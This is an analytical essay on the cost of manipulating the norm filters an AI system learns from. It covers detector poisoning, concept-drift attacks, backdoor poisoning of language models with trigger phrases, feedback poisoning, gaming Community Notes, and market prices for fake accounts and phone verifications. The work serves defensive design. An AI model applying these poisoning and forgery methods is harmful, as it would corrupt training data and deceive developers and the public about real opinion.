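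The limit on how far the attacker can move the estimate does not depend on the window length n. Repeating the calculation for a learner with unlimited memory, which Kloft and Laskov do not do, gives the same limit of ν/(1 − ν), but the attacker needs about 19,000 answers rather than 3,000 to get 90% of the way there. Doubling the memory therefore slows every attacker, along with every real change, without lowering the limit. Halving the attacker's share does lower it, which puts some targets permanently out of reach.

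The attacker also has to keep supplying its share for as long as it wants the estimate to stay where it is. If it stops, a learner with a window of 1,000 moves halfway back within about 700 honest answers. A gradual attack therefore has an ongoing cost, unless the system locks in the result, as a norm update with hysteresis might.

### When the ceiling gives way

The ceiling depends on honest data staying where they were. That is a fair assumption for web traffic, which does not care what an intrusion detector thinks is normal. Moral opinion may be different, because an AI system that talks to millions of people could bring some of them round to its own mistaken estimate. Suppose honest opinion follows the estimate a fraction φ of the way. The backward pull then falls from D to (1 − φ)D, and the ceiling rises to

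ν/((1 − ν)(1 − φ))

This extension is new and untested, but the direction seems right. If honest opinion follows halfway, the ceiling doubles and the octopus estimate can reach 4.2 instead of 3.6. If it follows all the way, there is no ceiling. Nobody knows what φ would be for a real system, and it probably varies a lot between questions people have thought about and questions they haven't.

The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest data after the sphere has moved. In practice some honest points will fall outside it, and by discarding them the detector increases the attacker's share of what remains. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by monitoring how often the detector rejects honest points. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The ceiling then becomes

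(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 23% of the data, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.30 to 0.31 radii, and a loose limit of 10% raises it to 0.44. This works well for network security. With norms, however, a real shift in opinion also puts honest answers outside the sphere, so the alarm would stop the system from learning the shift.

### Tests on real network traffic

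Kloft and Laskov checked their formulas on 20 classes of known exploit and 2,950 web requests recorded by a German research institute. When the attacker controlled all new data, it succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the original training points. When it controlled only part of the new data, the critical share needed for success ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. They then simulated one attack with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, which failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

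That is close for such a simple model. The shares are low because the exploits already resembled normal traffic, lying only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. It is hard to say whether the moral changes someone would pay for are that small, partly because there is no agreed way to measure them. A company that wants an AI system to be slightly more relaxed about its product may need only a small displacement. Reversing a settled view would presumably take a shift of several radii, and therefore control of most of the data.

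The idea of poisoning a detector slowly predates these results. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for large backbone networks that learned the main patterns in past traffic and flagged departures from them. In the group's early experiments, adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 24%. A slower attacker, who increased the volume by 5% a week, had a 50% chance of going unnoticed after three weeks. Each retraining added the previous week's false traffic to the detector's baseline.

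### A speed limit on the reference filter

A designer worried about sudden forgeries might add a similar check to the reference filter. Suppose the filter keeps a running average of a group's support, with a 12-month memory, and discards any monthly reading more than 3 percentage points from that average. The calculation below, which is also new, applies the fixed-window formula to this rule.

Although the attacker holds only a minority of registrations, it can set each month's reading by adding false supporters, so it fully controls the readings and the ceiling does not apply. It can keep every reading 3 points above the average, which raises the average by a quarter of a point a month. Starting from 35%, the reading reaches 50% in the 49th month, and the 24-month window ends in the 72nd. The check therefore lengthens the forgery from two years to six. At a detection hazard of 5% a month,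 the chance of avoiding detection falls from 29% to about 2.5%. The check does not increase the number of false supporters the attacker eventually needs, and it lets the attacker buy them gradually.

The filter can permanently block a real change, while a forger who knows its 3-point limit can stay just inside it. If true support rises by 4 points a year, the average falls further and further behind, and the gap exceeds the limit in the 16th month, when support is only about 40%. From then on the filter discards every reading, so the average stops moving and the gap keeps widening. Counting discarded readings after they have been consistent for a year or two would fix this, but a forger who exceeds the limit could then also get through by keeping false readings consistent for that long.

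### Telling real drift from manufactured drift

In research on data streams, concept drift is a change in the pattern a system is supposed to learn. The usual detection tools treat any change they find as real. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish valid drift, which a system should follow, from adversarial drift, which someone has injected to mislead it. False data injected during a stable period can make the system adapt to a change that never happened, which corresponds closely to forging. Attackers can also inject data that contradicts a real change while it is happening, and so slow or cancel the system's adaptation, which corresponds closely to blocking. The paper adds that false data can waste human experts' time, because it looks new and worth checking.

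They tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams of between one million and 9.6 million items. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the items a random wrong label. The detectors worked adequately at the lower rates, but at the higher ones many of the classifiers that relied on them were not much better than guessing. In another set, they injected up to 100 batches of 250 false items, each batch with its own coherent pattern, and all five detectors did worse than guessing. Those batches total at most 25,000 items, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. A small amount of organised false data therefore did more damage than a large amount of random error, so treating forged opinion as noise is likely to underestimate its effect.

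Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, a small neural network that learns what the stream normally looks like and gives suspicious items less weight, ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. The ranking is more informative than the scores, because the paper defines its robustness measure as a loss but its tables treat higher values as better. The attacks were fairly unsophisticated, with random false labels and false batches from standard data generators, so nobody was adapting them to the new detector.

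For moral change, the main difficulty is recognising valid drift at all. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a real change becomes more and more visible as the stream continues, while attacks may come in bursts and usually make up a small part of the data. A persistence window relies on much the same assumption, which a steady, slowly growing campaign would violate. Korycki and Krawczyk are surely right, though, that a system can't protect itself by treating everything new as an attack, because it would then never adapt.

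### Poisoned training data

Recent work on language models seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, which suggests that an attacker with a tiny share of the data can achieve almost nothing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on data that included a few poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

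The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

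The difference is probably because the clean data did not counteract the attack. In the centroid model, every honest point reduces the attacker's influence because all the data affect the same quantity. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in honest text, so the attacker supplies nearly all the data on how the model should respond to it, even though 99.9998% of the whole dataset is clean.

If that is right, what matters for a norm is the attacker's share of the discussion of that question. Suppose an AI system picked up its view of octopus farming from 1,000 web pages. Another 250 forged pages would make up a fifth of the discussion, however large the rest of the training data was. The same 250 pages about abortion would be a negligible share of millions. An attacker would then need far fewer forged pages to fake a shift on an obscure moral question than on a famous one, at least in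 a system that learns its norms from general text. This is an inference from the two results together, and no experiment has tested it.

In other ways the finding is weak evidence about norms. Souly and colleagues studied narrow behaviours that appear only after a trigger and are designed to leave the model unchanged otherwise. A norm has to affect the model's answers to many differently worded questions, whoever asks them. The researchers did not test whether the planted behaviour survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

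### Poisoned user feedback

User feedback is closer to what a norm filter would measure, since a thumbs-up on an answer to a moral question is a small expression of moral opinion. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an ordinary user could do to a seven-billion-parameter model if the developer trained it on users' ratings. The attacker could only send prompts and rate the replies.

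In one test, researchers tried to get the model to treat an invented animal as real. With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the model chose the false description in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before the attack. In another test, they promoted false financial news. About 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a significant effect. When honest ratings outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time, a rise of 39 percentage points from 34% before the attack.

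The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual doses, its open-ended answers about the invented animal and the false news did not change. False content appeared only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. A different training method also reduced the effect, to 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Insecure code was the exception, as 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make the model write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it something new.

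Moral views may well fall in the same category as the insecure code. A language model has already been trained on arguments for and against farming animals, so an attacker who wants it to favour one side would not have to introduce an unfamiliar idea. This is a reason to worry more about feedback than the open-ended results alone would suggest, although Hillel and colleagues did not test moral questions and both of their models were small.

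They also suggest why honest ratings failed to dilute the poisoned ones. The poisoned ratings all pushed the model in the same direction, while the honest ratings were mostly about other things and so did not counteract them. A filter in which every sampled participant answers the same moral question avoids this problem, because each honest answer then counts directly against the forged ones. But it protects only against attacks that go through the filter. If the developer also trains the model on unfiltered web text or user ratings, an attacker can try to change the model's behaviour through that data without changing the official norm, and a stricter filter would not raise the cost of doing so.

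## How a cross-group requirement changes the attacker's bill

A breadth threshold forces an attacker to win several groups but lets it choose which ones. In the reference filter the choice makes no difference, because the ten groups are identical and seven of them cost seven times as much as one. Real groups differ in size, in opinion and in how easily an outsider can join. If c₁ is the cost of forging a majority in the cheapest group, c₂ the cost in the next cheapest, and so on, then the attacker cost of a k-of-G rule is

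c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

This is a covering problem, which means finding the cheapest collection of items that meets a requirement. When every group counts once, the attacker solves it by buying the k cheapest groups.

### Small groups that count as much as large ones

The ten groups below have a total of one million participants and overall support of 35%, as in the reference filter, but they differ in size and opinion. At a 50% threshold, the formula for false supporters simplifies to N(1 − 2p).

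| Group | Participants | True support | False supporters needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 45% | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 30% | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 35% | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 50,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| 7 | 150,000 | 40% | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 30% | 40,000 | 150,000 |
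| 9 | 200,000 | 35% | 60,000 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 35% | 90,000 | 300,000 |

Winning seven groups now takes 110,000 false supporters instead of 210,000. At the invented price of $10 each, the bill falls from $2.1 million to $1.1 million, and the attacker can ignore the three groups that contain 60% of the participants. The designer would have to require nine groups to bring the number back to 210,000. Each additional group costs the attacker more than the last, but requiring nine or ten also lets one or two groups hold up a real change.

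The cost of faking support in a group depends on its size, how many members already hold the view, and how the group is sampled. Group 3 is six times as large as group 1 but needs only 2,000 more false supporters, because 45% of its members already hold the view. Thin sampling can matter even more. Suppose the same 200 panel members represent a group every month, and the attacker learns who they are. Buying 30 answers would then raise measured support from 35% to 50%, however large the group is.

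Some people who answer opinion polls already pretend to belong to groups that are hard to recruit. In February 2022, the Pew Research Center asked people in an online survey that anyone could join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Practically no American has one, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who claimed to be Hispanic and 2% of the rest. In a separate test in 2023, Pew found average errors for young and Hispanic respondents nearly twice as large as for the public as a whole. Bogus respondents mostly want the reward for finishing a survey, and they may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers are short of such people and less likely to turn them away. A k-of-G filter would create the same shortage because it needs enough respondents from every small group, and anything the designer does to recruit them faster would also help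 a forger.

### Weighting groups by depth

One remedy is to give small groups less weight. Müller and colleagues work out the mathematics of this for price feeds that take the weighted median of several trading pools. To find the weighted median, one lists the pools from the lowest price to the highest and stops where the running total of weights reaches one half. An attacker who wants to raise it must therefore raise the price in pools that hold at least half the weight. The cost of moving any one pool is proportional to its depth, the size of its reserves, so the attacker looks for

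the smallest total depth among sets of pools with total weight of at least ½

If all pools have equal weight, the attacker buys the shallowest half of them, just as the forger above buys the cheapest groups. Müller and colleagues prove that weights proportional to depth make the attacker's minimum cost as high as possible, whatever the size of the distortion. Their proof starts with the cheapest set of pools that contains at least half the total depth, which is what the attacker must buy under depth weights. If that set still carries at least half the weight under a different weighting, the attacker can buy it at the same price. If it doesn't, the remaining pools carry more than half the weight and contain at most half the depth, so they cost no more.

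For the filter, the natural counterpart of a pool's depth is the number of false supporters an attacker needs to capture a group. If a rule required groups with half the total weight, an attacker would need 50,000 false supporters under equal weights and 150,000 under depth weights. The theorem does not cover requirements above one half, where its conclusion can fail. Suppose two groups cost $3 million and $1 million, and the rule requires 70% of the weight. Under depth weights, the more expensive group has 75%, so the attacker can buy it alone for $3 million. Under equal weights, the attacker would have to buy both for $4 million. In the ten-group example, however, depth weighting still helps considerably.

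| Rule | Fewest false supporters | Groups in the cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten groups | 110,000 | 7 |
| Groups with 70% of the participants | 186,000 | 4 |
| Seven groups that also contain 70% of the participants | 198,000 | 7 |
| Groups with 70% of the total depth | 210,000 | Any number from 4 to 9 |

The depth rule is the most expensive to beat, but it would accept a shift that appears in only four groups, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring breadth. It would also be hard to apply. Anyone can read a pool's exact reserves and calculate what it costs to move the price, but a social group's depth depends on its size, how far its real opinion is from the threshold, and how hard it is for an outsider to pass as a member. Nobody knows the real opinion for certain, which is why the filter exists. The combined rule in the table uses only group sizes, which are easier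 to find out, and recovers most of the lost protection while still requiring seven groups.

Unequal weights make the attacker's planning harder in theory. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* began the formal study of this problem as one of bribing voters, with the American Electoral College as an example of weighted voting. According to *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, a briber can quickly find the best plan for an ordinary plurality election when voters differ only in weight or only in price. When they differ in both, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But ten groups have only 1,024 combinations, which a laptop can check in an instant.

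### Averaging across groups

A designer could instead average the groups' readings. For price feeds, Müller and colleagues find that a depth-weighted average costs roughly twice as much to move as a depth-weighted median when the distortion is small, because the attacker has to move all the pools rather than half the weight. For large distortions, the average can cost less to move, because each further push on a single pool gets cheaper once its price has tripled. Suppose one pool has a depth of 1 and another a depth of 99, with weights to match. Raising the median price tenfold costs about 146 units, but the attacker can raise the average tenfold for about 28 by pushing the smaller pool to 901 times its true price.

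Support in a survey can't exceed 100%, so an attacker can't exploit one group this way without limit. In the ten-group example, raising the plain average to 50% would take about 124,000 false supporters, compared with 80,000 to win six of the ten groups. But the attacker would place most of them in the smaller groups. The smallest would show 79% support, and only four of the ten would show a majority. An average can therefore take more false supporters to forge than a count of groups and still be a poor measure of breadth.

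Trading pools also differ from groups of people in how a change in one affects the others. If traders can move freely between pools, they buy where the price is low and sell where it is high until all the prices match. The attacker then has to pay for the depth of every pool, and Müller and colleagues show that the choice between a median and an average makes no difference. But a change of opinion that spreads from one group to the next saves the attacker money.

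### Shared costs and shared discovery

Adding up the separate costs of winning k groups overstates the total if winning one makes the next cheaper. Suppose a forger spends $1 million on software, cover stories and a supplier of accounts, and $300,000 on false supporters in each group. Winning one group costs $1.3 million. Winning seven costs $3.1 million rather than $9.1 million, because the forger pays for the preparations only once.

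Language and local knowledge used to limit this saving, because a campaign needed people who could pass as members of each group. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI weakens that limit. It says a single operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember their past, adapt their language and cultural references to each community, and fake agreement across political divides. The paper acknowledges that much of this is projection. Its main example from before generative AI is a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If the paper is right about the new tools, though, coordinating across seven groups could soon cost little more than coordinating within one.

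An attacker who persuades real people may save even more. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from many randomised experiments that the same persuasive information moves the views of different groups of Americans in the same direction and by about the same small amount. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both Republicans and Democrats slightly more favourable to it, though the two groups remain far apart. Coppock excludes cues about which side supports a policy, and accepts that the claim would be too broad if it covered every message and source.

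If one message moves every group equally, the cost of breadth depends on the most resistant group the attacker needs, rather than on a sum across groups. In the ten-group example, a rise of 20 percentage points everywhere would bring nine groups to 50%, so raising k from seven to nine would add nothing to this attacker's cost. Twenty points is far beyond the small effects Coppock reports, but even five points would cut the number of fake supporters needed for seven groups from 110,000 to 70,000. An attacker could therefore profitably combine some real persuasion with fake accounts.

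Sharing a network across groups has a drawback for the attacker, because investigators who find one part may find the rest. Müller and colleagues define the cost of holding a distortion for many periods in a row but leave open how to calculate it. For a filter, that cost depends heavily on how discoveries in different groups are related. The following calculation is new and assumes the reference filter's ten equal groups and a monthly detection hazard of 5%.

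If one network serves all seven groups and a discovery removes everything, the expected campaign for a 24-month window still lasts 48 months. If the attacker instead runs a separate network in each group, each with its own 5% monthly chance of discovery, investigators will find at least one in about 30% of months. If every such discovery restarts the window, the expected campaign lasts about 1,500 years.

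Breadth may protect less than this suggests, because the attacker can buy spare groups. The reference filter needs any seven groups to pass each month, and they don't have to be the same seven every time. The next table assumes that the attacker can rebuild a lost network within a month and that each set of 30,000 accounts costs $300,000.

| Groups the attacker holds | Chance per month that fewer than seven pass | Expected length of campaign | Approximate cost of accounts |
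|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | about 1,500 years | not feasible |
| 8 | 5.7% | 54 months | $8.9 million |
| 9 | 0.8% | 27 months | $6.3 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 24 months | $6.6 million |

With two spare groups, the attacker finishes in little more than the minimum time and pays less than the $7.2 million that a single shared network would cost, including restarts. The gap between k and G lets a real change pass despite a few dissenting groups, but it also protects the attacker against discovery.

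A designer could close this loophole by requiring each of the seven groups to complete its own unbroken 24 months. Even an attacker who held all ten groups would then have less than a 1% chance of meeting the condition in any given month. Real groups would have to meet it too, including those whose support hovers around the threshold. The figures for spare groups, like the earlier ones for spare networks, assume that discoveries are independent, which favours the attacker.

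### When the groups are forged as well

The attacks so far have taken the groups as fixed, but if participants choose their own group, the attacker can also move people between groups. Dey (2019), in *Gerrymandering*, studies an attacker who pays voters to change districts until a favoured candidate wins. Finding the best plan is NP-complete in all four main versions of the problem, and Dey concludes that district elections resist this attack quite well. But the hardness result concerns the worst cases of a large problem, so it gives little assurance that a filter with ten groups would resist the attack.

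The reference filter is very exposed to changes in group membership. Of its million participants, 350,000 genuinely hold the new view, exactly enough to fill half of seven groups. If someone redrew the groups to put all these people in seven of them, the view would pass with no false supporters and no change in anyone's opinion. More generally, a k-of-G rule over equal groups can pass with overall support of only θ × k/G. Supporters couldn't create this grouping by themselves, because opponents would have to move too. But if supporters in the other three groups all claimed to belong to the seven target groups, the attacker would need 105,000 false supporters instead of 210,000. An auditor would probably notice three groups with no supporters left, so a careful attacker would move fewer.

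Other systems don't ask people for their group at all. They infer it from behaviour, using a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known case is Community Notes, a service on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X shows a note publicly only if it appeals to people with different viewpoints, and Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar services. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, the core of X's algorithm predicts each rating as

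average rating + rater's generosity + note's quality score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The algorithm estimates all the terms from past ratings and represents each viewpoint as a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If only people on the left like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to the viewpoint term, so the quality score stays low unless people on both sides like the note. A note qualifies when its quality score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

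An algorithm that requires agreement across viewpoints, and infers those viewpoints only from raters' behaviour, has advantages as a moral filter. A thousand accounts with the same apparent viewpoint achieve very little, and nobody has to decide in advance which regions or faiths should count. But an attacker controls how its own accounts behave, so it can fake disagreement among them and then fake agreement on the note it wants to promote.

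Selvam and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulations on X's public data, which contained 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. Among notes less than two weeks old with quality scores below the median, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings if the attacker's accounts could take any viewpoint found among real users. The figure was 7.0% when the accounts were limited to the narrower range that simulated accounts actually reached. None of the notes that already scored badly enough to count as unhelpful could cross with so few ratings. The researchers also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which they consider undesirable.

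### What a false consensus costs

For the cost of manipulating one note, Selvam and colleagues propose

C = c_m + n_v·n_a·c_a + n_v·c_v

Here n_v is the number of ratings needed and n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating. The one-time cost of a model that predicts how the algorithm will score notes, c_m, is estimated at practically zero. The cost of an account, c_a, is estimated at $3 a month for a prepaid phone number, and the cost of casting one rating, c_v, at 5 cents of labour. With ten ratings and one account for each, the total is $30.50, of which accounts make up $30.

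The estimate counts only one month of upkeep, but X accounts must be at least six months old to rate notes. An attacker who had to keep all ten phone numbers active for six months would pay $180.50, but could use the same accounts on many notes. The formula also assumes that every account costs the same. Selvam and colleagues expect that to hold for dozens of accounts, but at a larger scale, bulk discounts might lower the price and the effort of avoiding detection might raise it.

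Neither figure measures what it would take to get a false note published on X, because the study simulated only the core of the algorithm and left out several obstacles. X also searches for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires helpful ratings from both sides of the viewpoint scale too, though this adds little protection because the attack already supplies them. Finally, a published note attracts more readers and ratings, which may get it taken down again.

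The most promising defence that Selvam and colleagues discuss is population sampling. Volunteers can still rate whatever they like, but X also calculates a score from ratings it asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful. An attacker then needs enough accounts for some of them to receive a request. If X asked one contributor in a hundred, to pick an illustrative rate, getting ten requested ratings would take about 1,000 accounts and raise the bill from $30.50 to roughly $3,000. X has deployed a version of the defence, but Selvam and colleagues don't measure how well it works in practice.

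Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which runs the service, and a fifth was an intern there. They had good access to the system but also had an interest in presenting its defences favourably. The main finding is unflattering to their employer, and other researchers can check it because X publishes the code and the ratings. The claims about the safeguards deserve more caution until someone outside the company tests them.

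Sampling would not make the reference filter another hundred times more expensive to attack, because that filter already chooses its respondents at random. Sampling raises the cost of attacking Community Notes because it stops attackers from choosing which notes they rate. When volunteers choose, ten accounts can gather on a note that few honest people have seen. A filter that let people volunteer opinions on any moral question would give forgers the same advantage.

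Besides using such accounts to promote a false consensus, an attacker can coordinate their ratings to suppress a genuine one, as *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation (2025)* found in simulations.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

Evidence from polling is discouraging for designers who hope to stop forged membership by checking people's details against official or commercial records. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults in which researchers tried to match respondents to a national database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their name and address, and the researchers could match just 36% of the full sample.

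The matched group was less reliable than the full sample. Answering yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions is a common sign of a careless or false respondent. The share who did so rose from 7% before the check to 12% after it, and from 10% to 25% among people who claimed to be under 30. Most people who refused to give their details seem to have been honest respondents who valued their privacy, while some false respondents supplied details good enough to produce a match, perhaps someone else's. A name and address are weak proof of identity. An in-person check would be harder to cheat, but it might also drive away honest participants, which would make a group cheaper to forge.

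Random selection makes bribery harder because an attacker can't know in advance who will be chosen. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question, combine it with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. But organisers select from a pool of volunteers, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition (2024)* points out that such pools are usually very unrepresentative and that volunteers report their own characteristics. Volunteers can therefore improve their chances of being chosen by lying about these characteristics.

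*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) cites earlier work on two panel selection methods that try to equalise everyone's chance of being chosen. Under either method, a dishonest volunteer can raise their own chance almost to certainty as the pool grows. The paper proposes choosing at random, with equal probability, among all the panels that satisfy the quotas, and proves that under certain assumptions no method resists misreporting better. Its algorithm could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

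Even the best way of selecting a panel can't remove all the benefit of lying about group membership. Suppose a panel of 100 comes from 1,000 volunteers, so the average one has a 10% chance of a seat. If a small religious group has five reserved seats and five volunteers, a sixth person who falsely claims to belong has a five-in-six chance. Lying helps most where genuine members are scarce, and those are also the cheapest groups for a forger to buy.

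Even if membership checks were perfect, the groups might not capture the disagreement that matters. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies (2026)* tested this by simulating panels of 20 to 80 people. Quotas for demographic characteristics, with or without political party, did not reliably make panels representative on a concern that the quotas left out, and the errors were similar to those of panels chosen without such quotas. Only a quota for the concern itself reliably fixed the problem. These results come from one pool of people, but they suggest how a k-of-G rule could go wrong. A view on farming octopuses could gain a majority of survey responses in seven regions even if almost everyone who cares about fishing communities, in every region, rejected it.

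Inferred viewpoints deal with this better because they track how people disagree, but they are the easiest kind of membership to fake. A designer could combine the methods by selecting verified people at random and grouping them by answers they gave before the moral question became controversial. An attacker would then need accounts with convincing histories before it knew which question they would have to answer. That would favour attackers who plan years ahead over those who react to events. Nobody appears to have tested how much it would cost either kind of attacker.

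## What fake participants and real persuasion cost today

The earlier examples used invented prices of $10 per registration and $5 per monthly appearance. On the open market, a false supporter can cost from a few cents to a few hundred dollars, depending mainly on how much proof of identity the filter requires. Changing a real person's mind usually costs more, and the attacker may have to do it again every few weeks.

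### Passing a phone check

Many platforms text new users a code to enter, as evidence that a person with a phone is behind the account. Vendors get around this check with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, renting out a number just long enough to receive one code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, an index of the prices of these codes that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms and changes daily.

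According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and selected from the top ten, favouring those that publish both prices and stock. A script collects the figures and averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock. Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the paper for the journal, considered the method sound, according to The Jerusalem Post. One of the vendors, SMSPVA, objected to the term "gray market" and said its customers include software testers and people protecting their personal data.

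The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies them to the 30,000 false supporters a forger needs in one group of the reference filter.

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | 30,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $147,900 |
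| Australia | $3.24 | $97,200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $7,800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $2,400 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. A filter that used countries as its groups would benefit from those rules only if it couldn't meet its breadth threshold without the expensive countries, since a forger would buy numbers in the cheap ones first. It would also have to check where each number comes from, or the forger could use British numbers everywhere. The Russian price is out of date, since Russia has banned registrations by third parties and vendors had suspended sales of Russian numbers by September 2025.

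Prices also vary by platform. On average, a verification cost 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and 11 cents for TikTok, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Other users can see the phone number tied to a Telegram or WhatsApp account, so a foreign number looks out of place and the attacker has to buy a local one.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook, where an account from one country can post about another's election without anyone noticing. They think influence operations probably caused the rise, which is plausible, though prices don't show who the buyers were. The effect is small in any case, since a 15% increase adds about $32,000 to a bill of $214,000 for 210,000 WhatsApp verifications. Someone attacking a moral filter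 has no election deadline and could spread the purchases over a year.

### What the phone price leaves out

When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor succeeded 21% of the time and another over 90%. Attempts failed mostly because platforms can now recognise virtual numbers. At 8 cents an attempt with no refunds, a working verification would still cost only 38 cents from the first vendor and 9 cents from the second.

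The account also has to survive. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it screens users by "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers. Suppose a filter's operator removes a share a of the false accounts each month and the attacker replaces them. Over W months the attacker needs

M × (1 + a(W − 1))

accounts instead of M. If the operator removes 10% a month, 210,000 false supporters become 693,000 over 24 months, which cost about $180,000 at the American price. At these prices, removing accounts hardly troubles an attacker unless the filter also refuses to count new ones.

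A filter that counts only established accounts pushes the attacker into a more expensive market. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. An established X account was therefore listed at about 170 times the price of a new phone verification. Part of that price probably reflects the account's followers, which an opinion filter might ignore, and sellers may accept less than they ask.

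The supply of old accounts could be a bigger obstacle than their price. Beluri and colleagues found only 3,319 X accounts for sale, and buying every listing on all five platforms would give an attacker less than a fifth of the 210,000 accounts it needs. But phone verifications are available by the million for the United States and Britain, so the attacker would more likely register new accounts and let them age, which costs little money but takes time.

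An attacker could also pay real people to register accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts from online workers for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Software that looks for accounts with a common creator can't be expected to catch these, because they have thousands of different creators.

### One phone, several participants

Designers often estimate an attacker's bill by multiplying the price of a phone number by the number of accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show that this can be far too high when one number can verify several accounts. If a number costs K, supports up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that it can't share, then g accounts cost

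g(K + c) with a separate number for each, but K⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared numbers

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. Take a $5 number that can verify five accounts and $1 of other costs per account. The 210,000 false supporters then cost $420,000, not $1.26 million. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to m, and it comes closest to that when nearly all the cost is in the number.

Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues find that per-account estimates overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Those prices are older than the Cambridge ones, and vendors who share numbers among customers have presumably already passed on some of the saving. Reusing numbers is common, though. The paper cites a study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts were verified with numbers used for five or more accounts.

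Limiting each number to one participant removes the saving from sharing numbers, at no cost to an honest person who registers once. Raising the price of numbers would make honest people pay more and still let the attacker share them. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, loosened a similar limit in 2023, from two relays per internet address to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

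### Stronger proof of identity

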